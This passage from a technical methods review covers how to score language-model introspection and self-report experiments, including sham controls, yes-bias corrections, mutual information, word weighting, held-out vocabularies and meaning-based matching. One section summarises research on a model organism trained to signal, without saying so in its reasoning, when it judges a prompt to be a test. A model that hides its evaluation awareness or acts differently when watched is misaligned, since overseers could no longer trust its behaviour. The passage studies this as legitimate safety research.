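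Lenient grading would give stock guesses more credit. Lederman and Mahowald told their grader, Claude 3 Haiku, to be "extremely lenient". They found it too permissive at times, and in a later analysis they searched for the exact word. Their list includes "fruit", "cherry", "lemon" and "banana", so a grader that accepted "apple" as a match for these would mark the same guess correct on all four. The shuffled baseline would remove that credit too, if the same grader also scored the mismatched pairs.

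### Sham trials and AUROC

For a question about whether anything has changed, the natural comparison is a sham trial. Let H be the share of altered runs on which the model says yes, and F the share of sham runs. For a plain yes or no, AUROC is:

AUROC = 1/2 + (H − F)/2

A model that always gives the same answer has equal H and F, so it scores 0.5. For graded answers, such as confidence ratings, AUROC compares random pairs of altered and sham runs, with ties counting as half.

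In Ferrara's results, Mistral 7B reported a change on 94.9% of the altered runs that gave a readable answer, which would look like excellent detection without the sham runs. But it also reported a change on 89.5% of the sham runs, so its AUROC was 0.527. In a larger set of 3,646 pairs, its AUROC was 0.501.

Another common measure, d′, is Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F), where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. It is also zero when a model always gives the same answer, but it can exaggerate small differences when both rates are near 0 or 1. For example, Gemma 2 9B had a d′ of 0.531 but an AUROC of only 0.511.

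The table gives the score Ferrara planned for each of the five questions, and the result.

| Question | Planned score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did anything change? | AUROC against sham runs | About 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs |
| How sure are you? | Whether confidence tracks correctness | 0.647 in the best model, near 0.5 in most |
| Where was the change? | Accuracy against chance | On 967 of 1,184 altered runs, the model said it couldn't name a layer; only 88 answers gave a number |
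| What kind of thing changed? | Accuracy over a fixed set of categories | No clear departure from chance |
| What did the change remove? | Exact, category and similarity matches | No score |

The last question has no score because it had no right answer for these alterations. Switching off an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, doesn't remove any concept that the researcher could name in advance. The "where" question failed because the model declined to answer, which is different from guessing badly.

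For detection, Ferrara also tested how large an effect could be consistent with the data, and found that any true advantage over chance is very likely below 0.0015 AUROC. This is more informative than a non-significant result, which a small study can easily produce even when there is a real effect.

A model's stated confidence can differ between altered and sham runs even when its yes/no answer never changes. Qwen2.5 7B said that nothing had changed in every run Ferrara could score (94 altered and 96 sham), so the AUROC of its yes/no answer was exactly 0.500. But its stated confidence averaged 0.62 on the altered runs and 0.86 on the sham ones. Someone who saw one run of each type and picked the less confident one as altered would be right 64.7% of the time. This was the highest figure among eight models, and Ferrara did not correct for having looked at eight, though the 95% interval (57.2%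 to 72.3%) is entirely above 50%. The alteration might make the model less sure of any answer, including answers unrelated to its own workings. Asking how confident it is about an unrelated fact would test this.

Unreadable answers can also create a false difference between altered and sham runs. In a battery covering three models, Ferrara could not read 14.4% of answers on altered runs and 11.1% on sham runs. Leaving those trials out gave a d′ of 0.022, while counting them as reports of no change gave −0.061. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, which rarely gave a readable answer, counting unreadable answers as no change produced an apparent d′ of 0.83 even though the model's report was constant. It is safest to publish both d′ values, along with the share of unreadable answers in each condition.

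*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) uses the same controls on vectors that represent pain. Injecting these vectors changed the model's behaviour, and the model could be trained to name the injected state without error. Without that training, its reports exceeded those in matched controls in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points.

### Injections that raise "yes" to any question

Sham trials can't correct for an injection that makes the model more likely to say yes in general, because they don't include the injection. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a concept while the model read a sentence, asked whether it had detected an injected thought there, and compared its logits (scores before softmax) for "YES" and "NO". Without an injection, the logit for "NO" was higher by 3.96. After they adjusted for this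 difference, detection appeared to be 97.3% accurate for the strongest injection at the first layer.

They then repeated the injections with Lindsey's control, which asks factual questions whose answer is no. At the setting that had given 97.3%, the injection moved the scores towards "YES" by 3.19 on the detection question and 3.22 on the factual ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and a mean difference of −0.01, so none of the effect was specific to detection.

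The correction therefore needs two subtractions:

Δ = [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] with the injection − the same difference without it

net shift = Δ for the detection question − Δ for the control question

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), which focuses on small open models, also reports that a general shift towards answering yes explained the whole effect across 40 settings.

Among larger models, Lindsey found no such general shift in Claude, and Lederman and Mahowald found little in the two they tested. Lederman and Mahowald also tried control questions closer in wording to the real one. At one setting where detection looked genuine, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes to the real question more often than to either control. At many other layers, however, Qwen was as likely to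 report an injection in another model as in itself. An unrelated factual question would have missed this bias, which is specific to talk of injected thoughts.

The choice between measuring shifts in probabilities and in logits also matters. When the probability of "yes" on a control question is near 0% or 100%, it has little room to move, so a large bias can go unnoticed. Vogel (2025), in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, injected the concept of a cat into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. With a prompt explaining how a model might introspect, the probability of "yes" on the detection question rose from 0.76% to 53%. On control questions it rose from 0.001% to 0.005%. Vogel treats this as no significant change, but the odds of "yes" rose fivefold, which a shift in logits would show. The odds on the detection question rose about 150-fold, so most of that effect remains after correcting for the shift on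 the controls. Without the explanatory text, the probability on the detection question rose from 0.15% to 0.52%, or about 3.5-fold. That is no more than the increase on the controls, although Vogel ran those with the longer prompt.

A better solution is to ask questions that a model can't get right just by tending to say yes. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which it was. They repeated this with the injection in each position, so a model that always picked the same number would average 10% accuracy. Llama chose correctly up to 88% of the time. They also made injections of different strengths into two sentences, asked which was stronger, and repeated the test with the strengths swapped. The best accuracy was 83%, against 50% for guessing.

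Both abilities appeared only with injection in the first few layers and fell to chance beyond about layer 10. In the early layers, the residual stream still mostly represents which word is at each position, so injecting a vector there may have much the same effect as changing a word. The results show that the model can identify which part of its context is unusual, but they are weaker evidence that it can distinguish a disturbance in its own processing from odd text.

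### How many bits a report carries

Mutual information measures how much the model's answer reduces uncertainty about its state, in bits. One bit is enough to halve the number of equally likely possibilities. If the model chooses a concept from a list, the formula is:

I = H(choice) − H(choice | injected concept)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is how unpredictable the choice is over all trials, and the second is how unpredictable it remains once the injected concept is known. If the choice is always the same, both terms are zero and it carries no information. In the ten-word example, the informed report carries log2(100), or about 6.6 bits, while the 350-word report that only halves the possibilities carries 1 bit.

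*Latent Introspection* develops Vogel's method and reports both detection and mutual information. The researchers injected a concept during the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the injection and asked the model about it. Because the conversation's text was the same on every trial and the injection had ended, the model could not learn the answer from the text or from strange words in its own reply. With a basic prompt, the average probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. With a document explaining how introspection might work, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

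The 39.9% that the paper calls sensitivity is an average of next-token probabilities, not a count of sampled answers. Random sampling would give about the same rate in the long run, but always taking the most likely token could give a very different one. In Vogel's similar test, "yes" had a probability of 53% for cats and 20% for bread, so always taking the most likely token would have made the model detect cats every time and bread never.

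The false positives matter here because the document describes the model as able to introspect, which might have encouraged it to answer yes whatever its state. That didn't happen in Qwen, but in Llama 3.3 70B the same document raised false positives to 97%, and accuracy averaged over injected and uninjected trials fell from 75.2% to 37.9%.

The yes/no controls are weaker evidence than they seem. Answers to questions with an obvious answer shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, but they also had little room to move. Answers to questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, compared with up to 39.1 points for the detection question under the same description of the injection. Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors shifted answers to the detection question by only 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for real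 concepts. But Ferrara points out that a random vector usually disturbs a model less than a meaningful one of the same size, so a fairer control would use noise that disturbs the model as much as the concept vectors do.

To measure mutual information, the researchers had the model choose from a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and an option for no injection. With the document, mutual information rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of a possible log2(9) = 3.17. This is equivalent to narrowing nine equally likely concepts to about 5.9 without the document and 4.3 with it.

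The researchers calculated these figures from the model's activations rather than from sampled answers. They applied the logit lens at layer 62 of 64, took the probabilities of the digits, removed the "no injection" option and rescaled the rest. The information peaked around this layer and dropped in the last layers. The 1.05 bits therefore measure what a researcher can read from the activations just before the output, and the model's actual answers would carry less.

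Using the model's answer probabilities instead of sampled answers avoids one source of error. Estimates of mutual information from small samples are too high because random guesses form accidental patterns. With 90 sampled answers (ten per concept) from a model choosing at random, the usual estimate would be around 0.6 bits on average, though the true value is zero. Researchers who use sampled answers should recalculate the estimate with the labels shuffled and subtract the result from the original estimate.

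The results for individual concepts show why raw hit rates are misleading. With the explanatory document, the model gave "programming" a probability of 99.7% when that concept was injected, but its average across all nine injected concepts was 43.0%. A coding model may favour that answer. "Love" reached only 38.9% when injected but averaged 4.8% overall, so answering "love" was much better evidence that the concept had been injected. "Death" got 5.9% when injected and 10.7% on average. "Cats" got 0.4% when injected, even though Vogel's cat injection had produced a strong "yes". Across the nine concepts, the model gave the correct one an average probability of 29.7%, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

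Mutual information can be high even when every answer is wrong. A model that always answered "truth" when "death" was injected and "death" when "truth" was injected would get full credit for distinguishing the two. A score for honest or useful self-reports should therefore include accuracy as well as mutual information.

### Explanations that remain

All these corrections can leave a positive score for a report that varies with the prompt but not with the state. Suppose half of the 100 prompts in the example were about cooking and half about law, and every readout included "recipe" in the first half and "court" in the second. A model could report the right word just by reading the prompt. Its matched recall would be 0.10 and its mismatched recall about 0.05, so its corrected score would be 0.05, and its reports would carry one bit of information. Shuffling only among prompts on the same topic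 would bring the score to zero. If every prompt is different, researchers can't use shuffling to tell whether a report depends on the state or only on the prompt, and need to compare the model with an observer who sees only the text.

Injection experiments can avoid this problem by keeping the text fixed, but an injection can make a model mention the concept without noticing anything, as Lindsey's ocean example showed. Because the word depends on which concept was injected, such an answer would still pass the shuffled baseline and identify the right concept from a list. Lederman and Mahowald tested how much this contributes by stopping the injection at the end of the prompt. Detection hardly changed, but from layer 50 onwards the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Much of the naming at those layers seems to have come from the injection pushing the model towards the word as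 it wrote.

*Latent Introspection* avoids that direct push by removing the injection before the question and asking for a digit. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injected concept could persist in the model and affect its choice without the model recognising it as an injection, and *Latent Introspection* accepts this limit. *Can LLMs Introspect?* found that models could not reliably tell changes to their internal states from changes to their input, which suggests that they detect anomalies in general. *Latent Introspection* replies that changing the input also changes the internal state, so the model might have access to the disturbance but be confused about where it came from.

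Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated the existing injection experiments on a wide range of models in December 2026. Shiller tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection, and how accurate answers relate to models' habit of denying that they have mental states. The results were "fairly messy", and Shiller concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. This doesn't refute Lindsey's results for Claude, because outsiders can't inject concepts into Claude's activations. Shiller argues that researchers with that access should now show that their models differ from the ones tested.

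## Excluding, down-weighting and holding out words

Generic words can change an informed report's score under precision and Jaccard similarity even with a shuffled baseline. Researchers can also decide in advance to exclude some words from scoring, give common words less weight, or score only words that nobody used while building the experiment.

### Stop lists and words from the prompt

A stop list is a fixed list of words that the scorer deletes from both the report and the readout. It usually contains function words such as "the" and "in", which reveal little about the subject. Some readouts contain little else. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) applied the logit lens to vectors that represent whole texts. In a Llama model, the top six tokens were "the", a comma, "a", a quotation mark, "in" and "that", so almost any report in ordinary English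 would match several of them. After the paper's filtering step, the top tokens included "activations", "viewpoints" and "representations".

Changing the lens can also remove this kind of filler. In an example from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the logit lens gave only fragments of punctuation at layer 42, with probabilities around 0.001. For the same state, the J-lens assigned a probability of 0.54 to the sport the prompt hinted at.

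An ordinary stop list would leave in "thinking", "answer" and "question", which are a bigger problem in introspection experiments than function words, so the constant report in the ten-word example would keep its recall of 0.30. A researcher could add these words by hand, but "thinking" is sometimes a true report, and the list would still miss unanticipated filler. If it blocked "thinking", for example, a report could still match on "imagine" and "imagery". An English stop list would also leave in Chinese filler. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* found that J-lens readouts can include Chinese characters for "what does this mean", which seem to affect how the model handles ambiguity.

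A stricter rule also deletes every word that appears in the prompt. Suppose the prompt in the ten-word example was "Answer the question: what's going on in your mind?" The rule would remove "answer" and "question", leaving eight words in each readout. The constant report would then score 1/8 and the informed report 2/8, which is the right order, although "thinking" still earns credit.

Excluding prompt words and their other forms can remove correct answers. When Anthropic's researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits, "fruit" was near the top of the readout and probably described the state accurately. Under this rule, a model that reported "fruit" would get no credit for it.

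It is better to write prompts that don't contain the target word. The prompt in the *Looped Transformers* example describes a boot hitting a sphere and avoids the word "ball". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) used 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts that only hint at an intermediate concept. In one, the model must name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so it has to think of a black hole before it can answer "event horizon". Leaving the word out prevents a model from copying it, though the model could still infer it from the text.

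### Weighting words by rarity

Deleting a word is an all-or-nothing choice. Inverse document frequency instead gives each word a weight that falls as the word becomes more common. If n out of N readouts contain a word, its weight is:

weight = log(N/n)

Weighted recall is the total weight of the matching words divided by the total weight of the readout. In the ten-word example, the three generic words appear in all 100 readouts, so each has a weight of log(100/100), which is zero. The other seven each have a weight of log(100). The constant report therefore scores 0, and the informed report scores 2 × log(100) / (7 × log(100)), or 2/7, whatever the base of the logarithm.

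| Report | Plain recall | Prompt words removed | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thinking", "answer", "question", "sentence" | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two correct specific words | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Two correct specific words, "thinking", "answer", "question" | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| All the specific words of 50 states, including the right one | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Even with rarity weights, recall rewards long reports. The 350-word list in the last row now gets a perfect score, though its weighted precision would be only 0.02. Calculating precision also requires weights for words that appear in no readout, such as "sentence", and the formula divides by zero for those words. A common fix is to add one to every count.

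These weights come from document search, and CIDEr introduced them to the scoring of image captions in 2015. It compares a machine's caption with human-written ones, giving less weight to phrases that people use for many different images. There appears to be no published test of these weights on self-reports, so the case for them rests on arithmetic and their use elsewhere.

The constant report scores exactly zero here only because its generic words appear in every readout. In general, a word found in a fraction f of readouts has a weight of log(1/f). A constant report containing that word will match on a fraction f of trials, so before division by the readout's total weight, the word earns on average:

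f × log(1/f)

With natural logarithms, this is zero when f is 1 and peaks at about 0.37 when f is about 0.37. The best stock words are then those that appear in roughly a third of readouts, not the most common ones.

The word frequencies in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* show how much weighting changes the scores. "Thoughts", which appears in 23% of readouts, would add slightly more to the score on average than "thinking", which appears in 58% (0.34 compared with 0.32). Those two words plus "feeling" and "conscious" would add about 1.14 per trial. One correct word that appears in only 1% of readouts would add 4.6, about four times as much, whereas under plain recall it added slightly less than the four stock words combined. Weighting therefore greatly reduces the credit for a stock report, but the shuffled baseline is still needed to remove the rest.

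The counts should come from readouts of the same model and layer, on similar prompts. Frequencies from ordinary text would be misleading, because a word such as "consciousness" is uncommon there but common in the readouts of a model told to introspect. Counting words in a separate set of readouts is also safer. Otherwise each readout helps to set its own weights, and any odd word that appears only once gets the highest weight.

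The weights are least reliable for rare words, which get the largest weights. A word with a true frequency of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 readouts, and a 26% chance of appearing more than once. Many rare tokens aren't words. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix*, the filtered list for a Qwen model included "anguage", "eca" and "agination". If "eca" appeared in one readout out of 100 and "orange" in five, their weights would be 4.6 and 3.0, so a model would lose more points for failing to mention "eca" than "orange". Researchers could cap the weights or ignore tokens that appear in fewer than, say, five readouts.

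Rare words can also make a result depend on very few trials. Dadfar compared 70 pairs of runs, with and without a vector added to the model's activations. Words in the "shimmer" family appeared only with the vector, and were more frequent in runs where the size of the activations varied more. But in most pairs the number of "shimmer" words changed little or not at all, so a few runs must account for much of the association. Giving these words extra weight for being rare would make the problem worse.

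### Keeping words back for the final test

Researchers usually choose stop lists and weights after seeing some readouts, and may tune them to those examples. The strictest remedy is to hold out part of the vocabulary until the final scoring.

Words can be held out from training or from metric design, and the two serve different purposes. If a model has learned to say "bread" when a bread vector is present, a correct answer may show only that it memorized that pairing. Testing it on concepts it wasn't trained on helps rule this out. Scores can also be inflated without any special training. Suppose researchers choose layer 40 because "orange" ranks highly there, then lengthen the readout until "lemon" appears. The scores for both words partly reflect those choices, so the researchers need to test the metric on other words.

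A full design therefore needs three sets of concepts.

| Set | People training the model | People designing the metric | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training concepts | May use | May use | Teaching the model to report |
| Design concepts | May not use | May use | Choosing the prompt, layer, readout length, stop list, weights and grader |
| Test concepts | May not use | May not use | One final scoring |

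If the researchers assign concepts to the sets at random, they can also compare the final scores across the sets. A drop from the training set to the design set suggests memorization, while a drop from the design set to the test set suggests that they tuned the metric to the words they had seen. They need the design and test sets even if nobody trains the model.

The split has to keep related words together. The 50 concepts in Lindsey's experiment include both "snow" and "frosts", and splitting the list at random could put one in training and the other in the test. Lederman and Mahowald chose concepts distinct enough to give separable vectors, but their longer list still includes the closely related words "grandfather" and "grandmother".

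To prevent this kind of leak, researchers could build the split as follows:

1. For each concept, collect its word forms, synonyms and translations, along with variants in spelling and capitalization. "London" and 伦敦 belong together, as do "orange" and "oranges".
2. Merge any groups that share a word, then assign whole groups to the three sets at random. The sets should have similar mixes of common and rare words, and of words with one token and several.
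3. Remove words with several unrelated meanings. *Sparse Readout Prism* points out that every sense of "bug" shares one row of the unembedding matrix, so a match on that token doesn't show whether the model represented an insect or a software fault. Such a word could also link many unrelated groups in the second step.
4. For a stricter test, keep whole categories together, so that a model trained on lemons isn't tested on cherries.

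Software can help group words with similar meanings. *Conceptizer* (2026), a method for training models on concepts as well as next words, grouped 49,387 words into 9,061 concepts. It used language models and WordNet, a database of word meanings, to generate synonyms for words in real sentences, then used another model to select the ones that fitted. Researchers could start from these groups, although they would have to add translations separately, and nobody seems to have used the groups for scoring self-reports.

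Researchers should fix the split before they look at any readouts for the test concepts. They should also fix the layer, readout length and matching rules before the final run, preferably in a public registration. For example, *Silent Dissent* registered its range of layers in advance. People who write prompts or instructions for a grader shouldn't use test words as examples. An automatic rule can still calculate rarity weights for the test words, as long as nobody changes the rule after seeing the results. If someone notices a missing synonym during the final scoring, the researchers can report a corrected score beside the planned one. If they want to make further changes based on what they found, they would need new test words.

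The closest published test is *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025), which fine-tuned seven models to detect and name injected concepts, using 500 concepts from 21 categories, and tested them on 121 other concepts. In a quarter of the training examples, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one, so that the models couldn't rely on the text alone. Qwen 2.5 32B detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts and named 71.2% correctly, with no false alarms. Before this training, none of the seven models detected more than 8.1%.

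The models must have learned more than 500 fixed answers. How much more depends on how different the new concepts were from those in the training set, since a close synonym there would make a new concept easier. With 121 new concepts, each counted as one trial, a naming rate of 71.2% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

Success on new words also doesn't guarantee success on new kinds of vectors. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tried several other ways of calculating concept vectors. Detection fell to between 1% and 9% with three of these methods, which produced vectors pointing in very different directions from those in training. These vectors may have represented the concepts less well, but the result shows that researchers have to specify what they held out.

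This test used injected concepts. No study appears to have scored reports against a lens readout using words held out from both training and metric design. The full design is a standard precaution in other areas of machine learning but remains untested on this problem.

### Measuring overlap across a split

Researchers can check a split by measuring how similar the texts on its two sides are. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, comparing descriptions of risk-takers with questionnaire questions. They built vectors from the descriptions, added them to the activations of four open models, and measured how the models' answers changed. If the descriptions resembled the questions, the vectors might change the answers just because of the shared wording. TheRKS questionnaires asked about the model's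 general attitude to risk rather than a measured state, but the problem is similar.

They compared every description with every question, using Jaccard similarity for shared content words and sentence embeddings for closeness in meaning. For example, one description was of someone who "happily bets a large sum on a single hand of cards", and one question asked about betting a day's income at the horse races. For this set of descriptions and the risk questionnaire, the most similar pair scored 0.300 for shared words and 0.722 for meaning.

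To set a ceiling, the researchers calculated the same scores for a control built from the questions themselves, which reached 0.667 for word overlap and 0.859 for similarity in meaning. The descriptions reached 45% of the first ceiling and 84% of the second, so checking only for shared words would have made the two sides seem much further apart. The scores of unrelated sentences would also be useful, since their similarity in meaning may not be near zero.

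Kocielnik and colleagues checked whether this overlap carried over to the vectors. The vector built from the questions had a cosine similarity of at most 0.036 with the one built from the descriptions, whereas two vectors built from different descriptions of risk-takers had similarities of 0.58 to 0.77. Shared wording therefore seems unlikely to explain much of this vector's effect. Shared wording is a stronger objection for a set of personality descriptions, whose scores of 0.400 and 0.717 against the personality questionnaire nearly matched the ceiling of 0.400 and 0.718.

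Even a careful comparison of content words can miss similar phrasing. The descriptions began "Act as if you're someone who", and the personality questions began "I see myself as someone who". A stop list would remove most of this shared phrasing. The researchers suggest that the shared phrasing may be one reason the risk descriptions affected answers to the personality questionnaire more than the risk questionnaire. However, when they removed the opening phrase, the effects on the two questionnaires changed together, so this explanation is uncertain.

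They also built 12 control vectors to find out which features of the wording mattered. One came from the difference between "Always turn over many cards" and the same instruction with "few cards". It changed the models' choices in a card game more than a vector built from explicit instructions to take risks did (2.9 compared with 1.9 on their scale). Another control, which changed the nouns but kept the number at 12, had no clear effect. Removing all 12 control directions from the vectors built from task instructions left only 32% of those vectors' effect on behaviour. The main shortcut was an instruction to choose a large number, which a stop list of risk-related words would have missed.

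### How a different word list changed a score

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) show in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* how much a lens-based score can depend on the words researchers look for. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it took a prompt to be a test, but not to mention this in its reasoning. They then checked whether the J-lens could predict the sign from the model's activations before it answered. Because the sign is a trained signal, this tests the lens rather than a verbal report.

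One readout, based on Anthropic's work, measured the probability of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted that of 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "bicycle". Another measured the probability of more than 40 words related to testing, including "exam", "benchmark" and "graded", and subtracted that of words related to ordinary use, such as "customer" and "real". The table gives the AUROC for each readout just before the model began reasoning.

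| Prompts | Two-word list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user requests) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (tests of evaluation awareness) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (hypothetical scenarios) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The median rose from near chance to a moderately useful level, although the model and its activations were the same. Both the test words and the words to subtract had changed, so the longer list of test words may not account for the whole improvement.

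The longer list was also the best of 22 readouts on these four sets of prompts. If all 22 were equally good and their errors independent, the best would beat the average by nearly two standard errors, or about 0.04, through luck. That is much less than the increase of 0.186. The greater risk is that the list works better on these prompts than it would on others.

Donnelly and colleagues report results for three other benchmarks that give some evidence of this. The longer list scored between 0.492 and 0.588 on them, and the two-word list did slightly better on one, MMLU. This isn't a clean held-out test, because the system prompts were different in most of these comparisons and nearly all the answers on some benchmarks contained the sign. The results are still a reason not to expect 0.717 on new prompts.

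A word list's score can also reflect the wording of the prompt. Every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. When the model had processed only the start of the prompt, the longer list scored 0.975 and the two-word list scored 0.022, which is almost perfect separation in the wrong direction. Neither result can be evidence that the model had recognized a test, because it hadn't yet processed the question.

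### Correct words that a list misses

Stricter word lists reduce credit for filler, but they can also give no credit to correct reports. If the list contains "sofa" and the model says "couch", an exact match fails. Adding synonyms helps, but models sometimes use words people wouldn't think to include. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) taught models made-up words for concepts and then asked for synonyms. For a word that meant flattery, one model offered "unrivaled". Asking the model for an "unrivaled" answer made its responses more flattering, closing 25% of the gap between its usual behaviour and the training examples, even though the word looks like a wrong answer. The paper calls such words "machine-only synonyms".

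Testing how a word changes the model's behaviour is one way to identify these synonyms without relying on human judgement. It works best for concepts that affect how a model answers, such as flattery or deliberate mistakes, and would be harder to apply to a concept like bread.

A score based on a fixed word list can even fall when descriptions become more specific. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained models to describe in words the differences between activations. In one test, the model being described was hiding a secret word, as in the game Taboo, and the researchers tracked how often the descriptions used words related to the game. In Qwen2.5-7B this rate fell during training at nearly every position, which fits a shift from describing the concealment to naming the secret word.

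Tokenization causes a different kind of error. The J-lens ranks single tokens, so it can show "black" when the model represents a black hole. A scorer that requires "black hole" will miss the concept, but accepting the first token would also give credit for black coffee.

Gong and colleagues tested how well a word can be identified from its parts. They took 500 held-out words that are normally single tokens, such as "airport", split each into two ("air" and "port"), and tried to pick out the original word from among the 500. The vector for the first part alone identified 29.0% to 58.2% of the words, depending on the model. Their own method, Concept Lens, has the model process the whole phrase and uses the activations that follow. It identified at least 98.0%.

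Concept Lens can therefore add whole phrases to a readout, but it first has to generate them as candidates. It does this by giving the model the prompt and a first token from the J-lens, and asking it to complete the concept. On the fill-in-the-blank prompts, it ranked the right phrase in the top ten between 23.1% and 61.9% of the time. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, this rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%, so most failures happened because the right phrase was not among the candidates.

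The candidate phrases depend partly on the prompt, which the reporting model has also read, so its self-report and the readout could agree because both drew on that text. Researchers could avoid this by fixing the list of phrases in advance, as part of the held-out vocabulary, and using the activations only to rank them.

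## Matching by meaning instead of by word

No list of synonyms is complete, so researchers can also compare texts by meaning. The four main methods are to measure how close the two texts' embeddings are, check whether both texts belong to the same category, have another model judge whether they match, and test whether another model can rebuild the activation from the description. All four can give credit to reports that are nearly right, but they may also give credit to uninformative ones.

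Suppose the reference is "orange", one of 100 equally likely concepts, ten of which are fruits. The table shows scores for four possible reports. The cosines are invented, the grades are guesses at what a judge would give on a five-point rubric, and the reconstruction scores depend on assumptions explained below.

| Report | Raw cosine | Rescaled cosine | Same category | Judge | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
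| "orange" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "lemon" | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| "fruit" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| "a concept" | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Fruit" is true and narrows 100 possible concepts to ten. This provides 3.3 of the 6.6 bits needed to identify the concept, so half credit would be reasonable. "A concept" is true on every trial and should get no credit. "Lemon" is harder to score because it is specific and close but wrong. The methods differ on whether it scores higher than "fruit", and category matching gives both the same score as the right answer.

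### Embeddings and their high floor

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The inputs to the score are the report and the reference, both as text. If their vectors are u and v, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

Unrelated texts should score about zero, but they usually score much higher because their embedding vectors tend to share a large component. Suppose every vector has length 1 and contains the same component c, and the remaining parts of unrelated texts' vectors are perpendicular to c and to each other. The cosine similarity of two unrelated texts is then |c|². If c accounts for 60% of the squared length, unrelated texts score 0.60, and a report can get that score without being about anything in particular.

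*BERTScore* (2019), a method for comparing machine-written text with human-written text, introduced a simple correction. It matches each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities. To find the floor b, the researchers paired random sentences from a large collection of web pages, using a million pairs for each language and embedding model, and took the average score. They then rescaled each score R:

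rescaled score = (R − b) / (1 − b)

A random pair now scores about 0 and a perfect match still scores 1. In the table, b is 0.60.

The correction makes scores easier to read but can't change how reports rank, because every score goes through the same linear formula. "Lemon" still scores higher than "fruit", and "a concept" still gets 0.10 because it is slightly closer to "orange" than a random text is. The shuffled baseline removes this credit if "a concept" is equally close to all 100 references. Random web sentences may also be a poor guide to the scores of single words. Researchers should therefore calculate the floor from their own reports and references.

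Embeddings also handle denials poorly. In Lindsey's ocean example, the model denied detecting anything, but the embedding of its answer would probably still be close to the embedding of "ocean". Ferrara warns that similarity scoring gives high scores to topical paraphrases, and plans to have people check a sample of the scores.

### Categories and judges

For category matching, researchers draw up a closed list of categories and assign the report and the reference to one category each. The score is usually accuracy or macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the individual categories so that common ones don't dominate. With ten equally common categories, a constant report of "fruit" would get an accuracy of only 10% and a macro-F1 of about 0.02.

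A model that knows only the category, however, gets a perfect score with half the information. Using smaller categories helps, but if "citrus" replaces "fruit" on the list, "lemon" still gets full marks and "fruit" no longer fits anywhere. A better solution is to divide the credit among all the answers a report allows. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, did something similar when testing whether descriptions of activations revealed a writer's age group or native language. Their judge listed every option compatible with a claim, and claims that covered several options got partial credit. For the 100 concepts, dividing the credit equally would give "orange" 1, "fruit" 0.10, "a concept" 0.01 and "lemon" 0.

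A judge model gets the report, the reference and a set of instructions, and returns a yes-or-no answer or a grade. It can recognize a denial and doesn't need a list of synonyms. How it treats vague reports depends largely on the instructions. The prompts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, like Lindsey's, tell the judge to accept "a closely related concept" and leave it to decide whether "lemon" or "fruit" is close enough. Bazzani and Mossing's prompt for injected concepts is a little more precise. It tells the judge to count synonyms and clear pulls towards the concept, but not a single incidental use of a common word in another sense.

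Telling the judge to mark down vague statements may not stop a model from producing them. Bazzani and Mossing used a judge's grades as part of the reward when training a model to describe activations. They told the judge to give vague statements almost no credit, but descriptions still became vaguer when they used the judge throughout training. One description of a text about a Korean language event at a university changed from naming specific (and wrong) universities to "likely university setting". They also told the judge to penalize errors heavily, so a safe general claim could still earn more than a risky specific one.

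### Rebuilding the activation from its description

The other three methods compare a report with words, so researchers first have to put the reference into words. Reconstruction compares it with the activation itself. The best-known version is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic. It has two parts, both adapted from the model under study:

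1. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word's embedding and writes a description z, made up of a few short passages.
2. The reconstructor reads z, without seeing h or the original text, and produces an estimate ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the squared error |h − ĥ|².

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

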